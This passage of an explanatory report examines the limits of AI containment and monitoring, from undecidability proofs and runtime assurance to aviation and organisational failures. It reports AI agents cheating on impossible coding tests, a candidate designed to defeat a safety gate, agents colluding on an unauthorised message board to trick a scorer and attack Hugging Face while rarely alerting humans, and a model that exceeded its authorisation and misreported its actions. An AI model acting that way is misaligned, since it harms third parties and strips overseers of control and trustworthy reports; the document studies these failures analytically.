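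The sceptic then gives Contrary its own text as input. If the checker predicts that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, Contrary finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no single program can solve every case correctly in finite time.

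Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program prints "hello". To find out whether a program P finishes, one could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also solve the halting problem. The theorem covers only behaviour, and some properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, are easy to check.

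The theorem still applies to AI agents, even though exchanging actions and observations with their surroundings looks different from computing an answer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows this by treating the whole history of the interaction as the program's output.

### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Their argument has these premises:

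- A superintelligent machine runs a program R, which takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output.
- R can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and D can include any input to such a machine.
- R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
- The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise.
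- A solution must always finish and must be right for every program and input.

The proof takes any program T and builds a second program that runs T and then performs the harmful operation. T harms nobody by itself because it has no contact with the outside world. The combined program therefore does harm exactly when T finishes, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Containment as defined needs such a checker, so no program can achieve it.

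The proof that harm is undecidable is sound, and is a special case of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues later narrowed the conclusion they drew from it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an early draft, argued that containment is impossible in principle. The published version claims only that "total containment" is impossible, and adds that an approximate method would at best have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

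### All programs or one program

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which mainly objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

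The premise about universal machines is meant to close this gap. If one machine can run any program, predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting every program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that even very capable systems would not need to run them. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would be too general for existing verification methods. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the theorem does not support. CSER accepts that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

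The same gap appears in other impossibility claims. One theorem in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) is that safe policies have measure zero, which roughly means a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but they are easy to find. Developers do not pick policies at random, so the theorem alone does not show that safe ones are hard to find.

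Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose building AI from parts with proven properties, in a way that guarantees it will stop. If such a system takes inputs of L bits, a checker can in principle test all 2^L of them. This makes the problem decidable, but testing soon becomes impractical, since 300 bits already give about 2 × 10^90 inputs. Checking each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default takes less computation, but it requires a test that recognises bad outputs. Melo and colleagues consider writing that test the main difficulty.

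They also point out that the guarantee can disappear when a developer makes a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, because the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee. If a system always stops, a checker could decide whether it is safe, but the system may still be unsafe.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking one finite system does not help if the system then rewrites itself. He proves that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will keep a safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

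That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Suppose a program rewrites itself every night but changes only the greeting on its screen. Its behaviour keeps changing, yet an engineer can show with a single proof that no greeting will ever break the safety rule. The theorem rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, but a proof may still be possible for a system whose changes stay within known limits. Gumbau Mezquita himself acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

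### Refusals and errors

A monitor does not have to decide every case, because it can approve only what it has verified and refuse everything else. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the containment proof, co-author Iyad Rahwan warns that an operator might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A time limit solves this, because the monitor can refuse any program it has not cleared by the deadline.

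The proof excludes such a monitor only because its definition of "containable" requires the monitor to let harmless programs run. Without that requirement, a monitor could prevent all harm by refusing every program. To be useful, a monitor has to approve enough harmless programs. Whether it can do so depends on the programs it receives, which Rice's theorem does not describe.

Proving a problem undecidable also doesn't show how often a checker will be wrong. According to *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), any program that tries to solve the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases. But infinitely many failures can still be rare. A checker that failed only on cases 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would fail infinitely often, but only six times in the first million cases.

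A low average error rate is less reassuring if the system being tested is looking for cases the test gets wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an AI system, and constructs a candidate that defeats it. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. This requires the gate's code and enough computing power to run it. Developers can make both harder to get, though a capable system might predict the gate's verdict with less computation.

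Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about tests. If a checker examines a finite set of inputs and approves any system that passes on all of them, it will approve some system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. His construction works only if the inputs are known in advance. If the tester draws them at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. A system that misbehaves on one input in a million has about a 99.9 per cent chance of passing them, so random testing is unlikely to catch rare failures.

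### What a running monitor can establish

Monitoring a system as it runs is easier than predicting everything it might do, because the monitor only needs to stop the system when the next step would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. In one of his examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor records when the program reads a file and blocks any later attempt to send.

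The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" is harder to monitor. A request that has waited a year may be answered tomorrow, and even if every request so far has been answered, the next may never be. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) explains that the monitor can never reach a verdict, because any finite record can continue in ways that satisfy or break the rule.

"The backup will eventually finish" falls between these cases. A monitor can confirm it when the backup finishes, but no finite record can refute it. Researchers still count it as monitorable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the classical definition, under which a property is monitorable if every finite record could continue in some way that settles whether the property holds. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that all safety properties and all promises like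 the backup one meet this definition. Meeting it does not guarantee that a verdict will ever arrive. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) compares several rival definitions and calls the term's meaning "a murky question".

This matters for definitions under which control is lost only if it can't be regained. "People will eventually regain control" is the same kind of promise as the one about the backup. A record of events can confirm it but never refute it, so no monitor can observe that a loss of control is permanent. A governing system needs a model of what could still happen, such as an estimate of the recoverable set, to conclude that the loss is permanent.

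A deadline makes such promises easier to check. Schneider notes that "nobody waits longer than a set maximum" is a safety property, while "nobody is denied access forever" is not. However, a monitor with a 60-second limit will raise an alarm over an answer that arrives after 61 seconds. It also cannot stop time from passing, so it can detect a missed deadline but not prevent it.

Watching one run of a program, however long, is not enough to answer some questions about it. Schneider's example is whether a program leaks information, which depends partly on what it would have done in other runs. Whether an AI system behaves well only because people are watching is the same kind of question, since the answer depends on what it would do unwatched.

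### Does a governor need a model of what it governs?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often cite its theorem as proof that a government or company must understand what it governs. In the theorem, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. The best regulators make the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action.

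In the theorem, "model" means only this fixed rule from states to actions. The rule can ignore the state if one action works every time. The tortoise's shell from the previous section would therefore count as a model, although it contains no representation of falling stones. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to the state. It applies only to the best regulators, while many governors only have to be good enough.

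Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved something closer to the slogan in 1976. For certain linear systems, a controller that cancels a persistent disturbance completely, even when its estimates of the system are slightly off, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Such a controller could still be unable to detect when a new kind of disturbance was beyond its control.

### Self-measurement and monitors of monitors

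The physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer argued in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. A simple version of the argument uses counting. Suppose a machine consists of ten on-off switches, three of which serve as its display. The machine has 1,024 possible states and the display has eight, so at least one display reading must correspond to 128 or more machine states.

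The limit applies to complete self-knowledge, which a governing system rarely needs. One of the display switches could reliably show whether the seven others were all off. An observer outside the machine could distinguish all 1,024 states. A ministry cannot keep a record of everything about itself, including the record, but it can find out that its inspectors have stopped visiting factories.

It then has to trust whoever reports on the inspectors. Melo and colleagues describe the same regress for computers, where checking every state of one machine takes a much bigger machine, which needs an even bigger one to check it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress never ends for AI, because a supervisor weaker than the AI will have blind spots, and one strong enough to avoid them will be just as hard to verify.

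His proof assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself, but a supervisor can be powerful without doing so. It also assumes that the supervisor must check everything the AI might do. A small fixed program that blocks every network connection outside an approved list does much less, and engineers can verify it once. The regress can therefore end at such a program. The blind spots remain, because the program will miss harm that an AI system does through an approved connection.

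### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He accepts that people can fully control a simple, fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. He is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He expects people to face this case eventually, perhaps with only one chance to get it right.

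The strongest version of the argument is that no method can verify every possible program, and that a self-improving superintelligence will not stay among the programs that people can verify. Some chance of failure would therefore always remain, and even a small chance would be too much because a single failure could end humanity.

Only the claim about verifying every program is a theorem. Whether a superintelligence would stay within what people can verify depends on how it is built. Yampolskiy has reason for pessimism, since developers now train large models instead of assembling them from proven parts, but his prediction is a forecast. The lack of a proof also doesn't imply a chance of failure, because an unverified system may be perfectly safe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question.

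Disaster need not be inevitable just because the chance of failure never reaches zero. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 63 per cent. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2 per cent forever. Yampolskiy could reply that 2 per cent is far too high when extinction is at stake. That is a serious argument for caution, but it depends on a judgement about acceptable risk.

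Yampolskiy's focus on the worst case also limits what he can conclude. As he says, a solution for the hardest case would cover the easier ones, but the easier ones might be solvable even if the hardest is not. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for proof and states that the control problem "is not solvable", but in the next paragraph he writes that nobody knows its status "with any degree of confidence". He is right that nobody has proved control to be possible either, so the question remains open.

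Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, describes a research programme intended to supply the missing proofs. The entry lists impossibility theorems among its aims but does not give one. It also defines general AI as a system for which it is "inherently undecidable" whether its builders alone have fully determined its goals and behaviour. This makes part of the conclusion true by definition, and someone would still have to show that the AI systems people build fit that definition.

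## How do automated systems recognise that a situation exceeds their competence or authority?

A heating system keeps a greenhouse at 20°C by adjusting a hot-water valve. The valve is 30 per cent open when a pane cracks, and as the crack widens the valve has to open another 5 percentage points each day. The thermometer still reads 20°C until the valve is fully open on the fourteenth day, after which the greenhouse starts to cool. A gardener could notice the crack within a few days by checking the valve, but would not learn of it from the thermometer until the heating had reached its limit.

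Engineers can still fit an alarm to the valve despite the impossibility proofs in the previous section. They have worked for decades on machines that detect their own limits, and the methods work best where someone can write those limits down.

### Masking and decompensation

The greenhouse heating masks the crack by compensating for it. A stronger system would mask it for longer, and the crack would be wider by the time anyone noticed.

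In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat use the term "decompensation" for the collapse that occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while disturbances keep coming. Doctors use the same word when a failing heart can no longer keep the circulation going by working harder. Woods and Branlat take some of their examples from urban firefighting. A fire service's response times can look normal while its reserve of engines shrinks, until a call comes in and no engine is left.

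China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard, decompensated in this way over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. It was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when the outermost engine on its right wing lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

With one engine out on the right, the remaining thrust pulled the nose to that side. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot had no control over the rudder. It held the aircraft level with the ailerons and spoilers, the panels on the wings that make an aircraft roll. As the aircraft lost speed, these panels became less effective, so the autopilot had to move them further.

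The crew were busy with the engine. The captain told the flight engineer to try restarting it at 41,000 feet, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000. As the speed kept falling, the captain switched off the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. This also removed the correction that had been holding the wings level, and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived into cloud. It fell more than 31,000 feet before the captain, able to see the horizon again, stabilised it at about 9,500. Two people were seriously injured.

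During the roll, the captain's, the first officer's and the standby attitude indicators all turned on their sides. They agreed with one another, and the pilots saw no failure warnings on them, but the first officer concluded that his and the captain's had malfunctioned. The crew did not recognise the roll even though the instruments had detected it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. As in the greenhouse, the size of the correction was the early evidence. An alarm triggered by how far the autopilot was moving the roll controls could have sounded while the wings were still close to level.

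### Handing over to a person

Two years before the accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor what they control for unusual changes, and to fail obviously.

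Her main irony is that designers automate whatever they can but still rely on the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and they lose manual skills they no longer practise. The operator therefore takes over when the situation is most abnormal, with little recent practice and little idea of how it arose. The captain of Flight 006 took manual control of an aircraft that needed a large correction, without having followed how that correction had built up.

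Bainbridge also pointed out that some machines are given decisions because they make them faster or better than people. An operator cannot check such decisions as they happen, so a person put in charge of the machine has an impossible job and is not the safeguard they appear to be.

A warning before a handover is useful only if the person can still act on it. The machine has to give the warning early enough for the person to recover from a clumsy first attempt, and it should show how much correction it has been applying. An autopilot that disconnects at the limit of its range gives the pilot neither that time nor that information.

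### Runtime assurance

Some engineers avoid the problem by having the machine hand over to a simpler one, an approach they call runtime assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them.

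The car from an earlier section, which needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v, shows how the rule works. The engineers first state the limit that the car must not hit the wall. They then build a simple controller that only brakes hard, and work out the states from which it can stop the car before the wall. For this car, those states are the same as the recoverable set. For most machines, the simple controller's set is smaller than the recoverable set, because one fixed strategy can't always match the best choice of action.

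Every tenth of a second, a monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the car and checks whether the simple controller could still stop it from there. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 80 metres from a wall, and the complex controller wrongly commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the car would be doing 30.3 m/s, with 77.0 metres left and 76.5 needed to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the complex controller repeats the command, the next step would leave 73.9 metres with 78.0 needed to stop, so the monitor rejects it. The simple controller then brakes, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall.

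The monitor responds the same way whether the complex controller accelerated because of a software bug or because the road was unlike any in its training, so it does not need to identify the cause. This is a big advantage when the controller is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If there is almost no room left to pull up, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, the system takes over and pulls the aircraft up.

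This method depends on the monitor having accurate figures. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car in the example needs about 115 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the monitor followed its rule. A faulty speedometer that feeds both the complex controller and the monitor would give both the wrong speed. The simple controller also needs a safe action to take, such as braking to a halt, which is often safe for a car but impossible for an aircraft in mid-air.

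Researchers rarely measure how robots behave when such assumptions fail. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for this. One test degrades a robot's working conditions during a task, for instance by making its sensors less reliable, and records how long the robot takes to detect the change and how often it continues when it should not. Ordinary robot benchmarks count completed tasks, so they would record a success even if the robot should have stopped and finished the task only by luck.

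### Operational design domains

A carmaker cannot verify automated driving for every road and kind of weather, so it limits where and when the system may drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It might cover only daytime driving below a certain speed, without snow, on motorways with a central barrier. Because these limits are written down, part of the system's competence is as easy to check as its authority.

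SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies automated driving systems by level. When a vehicle leaves the conditions its system was designed for, a Level 3 system signals a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" without human help, for example by stopping at the side of the road.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, quantifies Bainbridge's problem. After asking the driver to take over, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it covers about 360 metres in that time. The system therefore has to recognise the edge of its domain about 360 metres in advance or cope with whatever lies beyond it. The end of a motorway is easy to recognise that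 early because it is on the map, but a bank of fog is much harder.

Some items on the list are also harder to check than others. A car can measure its speed and position well, but it detects heavy rain partly with cameras that the rain impairs.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed a different weakness. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo later said that its driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but their requests came faster than staff could answer them. Some taxis waited long enough to worsen the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

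Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, so no single car was clearly outside the conditions it was designed for. Cars that were unsure asked for help, as Waymo intended, but together they used up the staff available to respond. The limit on a fleet's competence may therefore not appear among the conditions that any one car checks. Stopping was also a poor fallback, because a car stopped at a junction during a blackout blocks other traffic, including fire engines.

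### Unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can list every situation in advance, so many researchers have tried to build systems that detect when an input is unlike anything in their training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

The simplest method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in a 2017 paper, uses the system's own confidence. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs gives each photograph a probability of being a cat and a probability of being a dog. If neither is high, the photograph may show something else. But the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent whatever the photograph shows, and the classifier may well give a photograph of a lorry a 95 per cent probability of being a dog.

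Another method trains a model on normal inputs and flags any new input to which the model assigns a low probability. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a case in which this method failed. They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had been trained on.

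In "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues investigated whether any learning method could avoid such failures. In their setting, the learner sees only familiar examples. They call the task learnable if some method, given enough of these examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

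Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable if they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a bank trains a detector only on honest customers' payments, and thieves sometimes make payments that look the same. Whether the detector should flag such a payment depends on how common thieves are, and the training data contain no information about thieves.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, telling them apart is not learnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs, the unfamiliar ones could be anywhere among them, and the model has limited complexity. Such a model can draw only certain boundaries around the inputs it has seen, and some unfamiliar inputs will fall on the wrong side of every one.

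Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which the task is learnable. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough to separate them in any way. Others restrict which distributions the inputs can come from. In practice, a designer has to know something in advance about the inputs the system might receive. The result resembles the theorems on program checking in the previous section, since it rules out a detector that works in every possible case but not one for a well-understood factory line.

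The popular methods may have a more basic flaw. "Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions", a 2025 paper by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, argues that methods built on ordinary classifiers measure something other than unfamiliarity. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat, which is a familiar subject, but quite certain about its label for a lorry, which it was never trained on. The paper found that larger models and more training data do not fix this problem.

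### Questions without an answer

The most awkward inputs for language models are often familiar ones. For example, a pet owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The wording is ordinary and the arithmetic is easy, but nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models hold back from answering when they should. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training or leave out information the model needs. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. A model passed if it said that it did not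 know, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing.

The 20 models declined to answer nearly all the questions in one set about unknown facts, but almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made hardly any difference to the average performance of Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer. Two reasoning models abstained, on average, 24 per cent less than the ordinary models from which they were made. The reasoning models often invented missing information. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Allowing them to reason for longer improved their accuracy on solvable problems but generally made them abstain even less.

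A likely cause is the reward used in training. A developer who wants a model to solve maths problems rewards correct final answers, and if every training problem has an answer, "I can't tell" never earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of training and found, consistent with this explanation, that abstention fell at the stage that rewards checkable answers. Careful instructions improved the results, but the researchers doubt that instructions can solve the underlying problem.

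The scores are approximate, because another language model judged whether each answer counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human judgement 88 per cent of the time on a sample. They are also weak evidence of how today's models would do, since the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are well behind those of 2026. The finding about rewards may still apply, because developers still train models on problems with checkable answers.

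The doubts in the reasoning suggest that some models detect the problem but fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap in reasoning models, which could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but did not decline to answer the unsolvable ones. If that is right, a developer could try to read the internal signal and stop the model before it answers.

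It is less clear whether a useful signal is always present. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for warning signs inside three models shortly before they settled on a wrong answer. One model showed a sign 57 tokens ahead, enough time for another program to step in, and the other two showed none. When the first model chose its words with some randomness, as models normally do in use, the sign appeared in only 34 per cent of cases. The evidence is weak because Ruddell works alone at a small company, the models are small (at most 7 billion parameters), and he provides the exact detection formulas only on request.

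### Impossible tasks

An agent that works for hours can do more than answer or decline. If it finds that its task is impossible, it can stop and report this, or look for a way to appear successful.

ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, tests coding agents for the second kind of behaviour. The researchers altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions, so they counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, cheated on about three quarters of the tasks in one version. In another version, giving it an explicit way to stop and ask for a human cut its cheating rate from more than half to about one in ten. An agent may therefore continue with a hopeless task partly because nobody has given it an acceptable way to stop.

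In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger test of this kind when it gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software using a specified weakness. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some tasks in which the weakness did not allow a break-in. The evaluation ended in the attack on Hugging Face.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, and that many were very confident of this. The agents looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. By then they had noticed other agents running alongside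 them, and about 1,200 joined an unauthorised message board where they worked on the problem together. The attack grew out of that search, since the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agent that opened the board had already determined that it could not solve its task legitimately. It had correctly recognised the limit of its competence, and it then asked other agents for ideas. Greenblatt attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent".

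The incident does not show how common this behaviour is. The investigators examined only agents that had used the message board, so an agent that gave up and reported its task as impossible would not appear in their data.

### Limits on authority

An agent has reached a limit of competence if it cannot solve a task, and a limit of authority if it could solve the task by entering someone else's computer. Qin and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a system "can do" and what it "may do". For example, a robot might be able to open a restricted door and might even finish its task sooner by going through it.

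A system can learn the limits of its authority only from the people who set the rules, who must either state those limits in advance or be available to answer questions. More skill does not help it find them, because trying an action shows only whether the system can do it, not whether it is allowed to.

In July 2026 the agents often knew that they were exceeding their authority. The METR and Redwood investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Agents often stated that what they or others were doing was not what the task intended, and the investigators found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off soon joined the attack. Another agent acknowledged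 in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

A few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another avoided an action that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines, although it went on investigating with stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, but first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of an outsider, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto. These agents could evidently pause at a boundary and ask for permission, but the one that asked for permission asked other agents.

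Agents hardly ever considered telling a human about the unwanted activity. METR reports that an automated search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and that none of them did. The investigators had 285 transcripts at one stage and about 1,300 by the end, and they do not make clear which set they searched, so the share is somewhere between 0.2 and 2 per cent. The search may also have missed some cases, because it relied on AI models, which the investigators warn are often unreliable.

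The search covered reporting misconduct, mainly by other agents. It did not count how often agents considered asking a human for permission to act, which would more directly measure whether they recognise the limits of their own authority.

The agents' reasons for not reporting suggest at least two faults. Some agents treated reporting as outside their task. Others saw no way to report because they had no user to write to, although METR notes that they did not look for a way. Developers can fix the second fault by giving every agent a way to reach a person, much as ImpossibleBench did, but an agent that considers reporting someone else's job might not use it.

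Two months later, in September 2026, similar problems led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Inaccurate reporting is a separate danger, because a person who supervises an agent through its reports will not learn that it has overstepped.

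According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a job is finished. Jain said it was difficult to find the balance between staying in scope and pushing through obstacles.

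An agent can, in principle, be persistent and still respect limits. A locksmith who tries twenty picks on a customer's front door is persistent, while one who climbs in through the neighbour's window has exceeded his authority. But if a developer rewards an agent only for reaching its goal, both kinds of behaviour earn the same reward. To train the agent to tell them apart, the developer has to check how it reached the goal, which requires an accurate account of what it did.

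## Why do organisations miss or discount signs that they are losing control?

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned the army's information centre, where the officer on duty was expecting American bombers from California. He told them not to worry about it. Less than an hour later, Japanese aircraft bombed the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

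The soldiers detected the attack, but the officer did not recognise it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why organisations often fail at this point, when someone inside them already has the evidence.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could have been so unprepared despite so many warnings. American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. According to History News Network, she drew on 39 volumes of congressional hearings and concluded that the main difficulty was separating the reports that pointed to what actually happened (signals) from the flood of reports that pointed to something else (noise).

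Much of the noise was plausible. Some reports suggested attacks on Siberia, the Panama Canal, the Philippines or the Dutch East Indies, and Japan did attack the last two. Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where ships lay in the harbour. That now looks like preparation for a raid, but Tokyo also asked about ships in other ports.

Collecting more reports brings in more noise along with the signals, and a clearer picture takes time to form. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a decision problem in which an analyst who has seen some signals can alert her superiors now or wait until she knows more. The right choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is developing.

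### How disasters incubate

Noise can explain why an officer misreads one radar report, but some organisations overlook a danger for years. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) used the public inquiries into three British disasters to look for common causes.

One was at Aberfan, a mining village in Wales. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) recounts that a tip of colliery waste 500 feet above the village began to slide at 9.15 am on 21 October 1966. It buried a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

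Engineers had known for decades that coal tips could slide. After one slid across a busy road at Cilfynydd in 1939, an engineer at a coal company wrote a memorandum on the danger, according to the tribunal report quoted on the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2016). In 1963 a council engineer sent the National Coal Board, which owned the Aberfan tip, a letter headed "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools".

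Turner called the years before such a disaster the incubation period. Events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate, but people either miss them or explain them away. Eventually one event sets off the disaster and exposes the others. Turner found that organisations often dismissed complaints from outsiders and were reluctant to fear the worst.

He also found that a real but smaller danger, which he called a decoy, could distract people from a larger one. At Hixon in 1968, the crew of a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer slowed to walking pace at a railway level crossing because they were worried about touching the overhead power lines. The lorry needed about a minute to cross, but the automatic barriers gave only 24 seconds' warning of a train. The collision killed 11 people.

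*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, quotes his suggestion that decision-makers can coordinate partly because they all agree to neglect the same things. A coal board whose managers treated every waste tip as a possible landslide would have had less time for mining coal. But if all the managers neglect the same danger, they are unlikely to correct each other, and a complaint from outside may be the only warning.

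### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The organisations Turner studied mostly failed to take a danger seriously. NASA, the American space agency, repeatedly examined the danger that later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and judged it acceptable.

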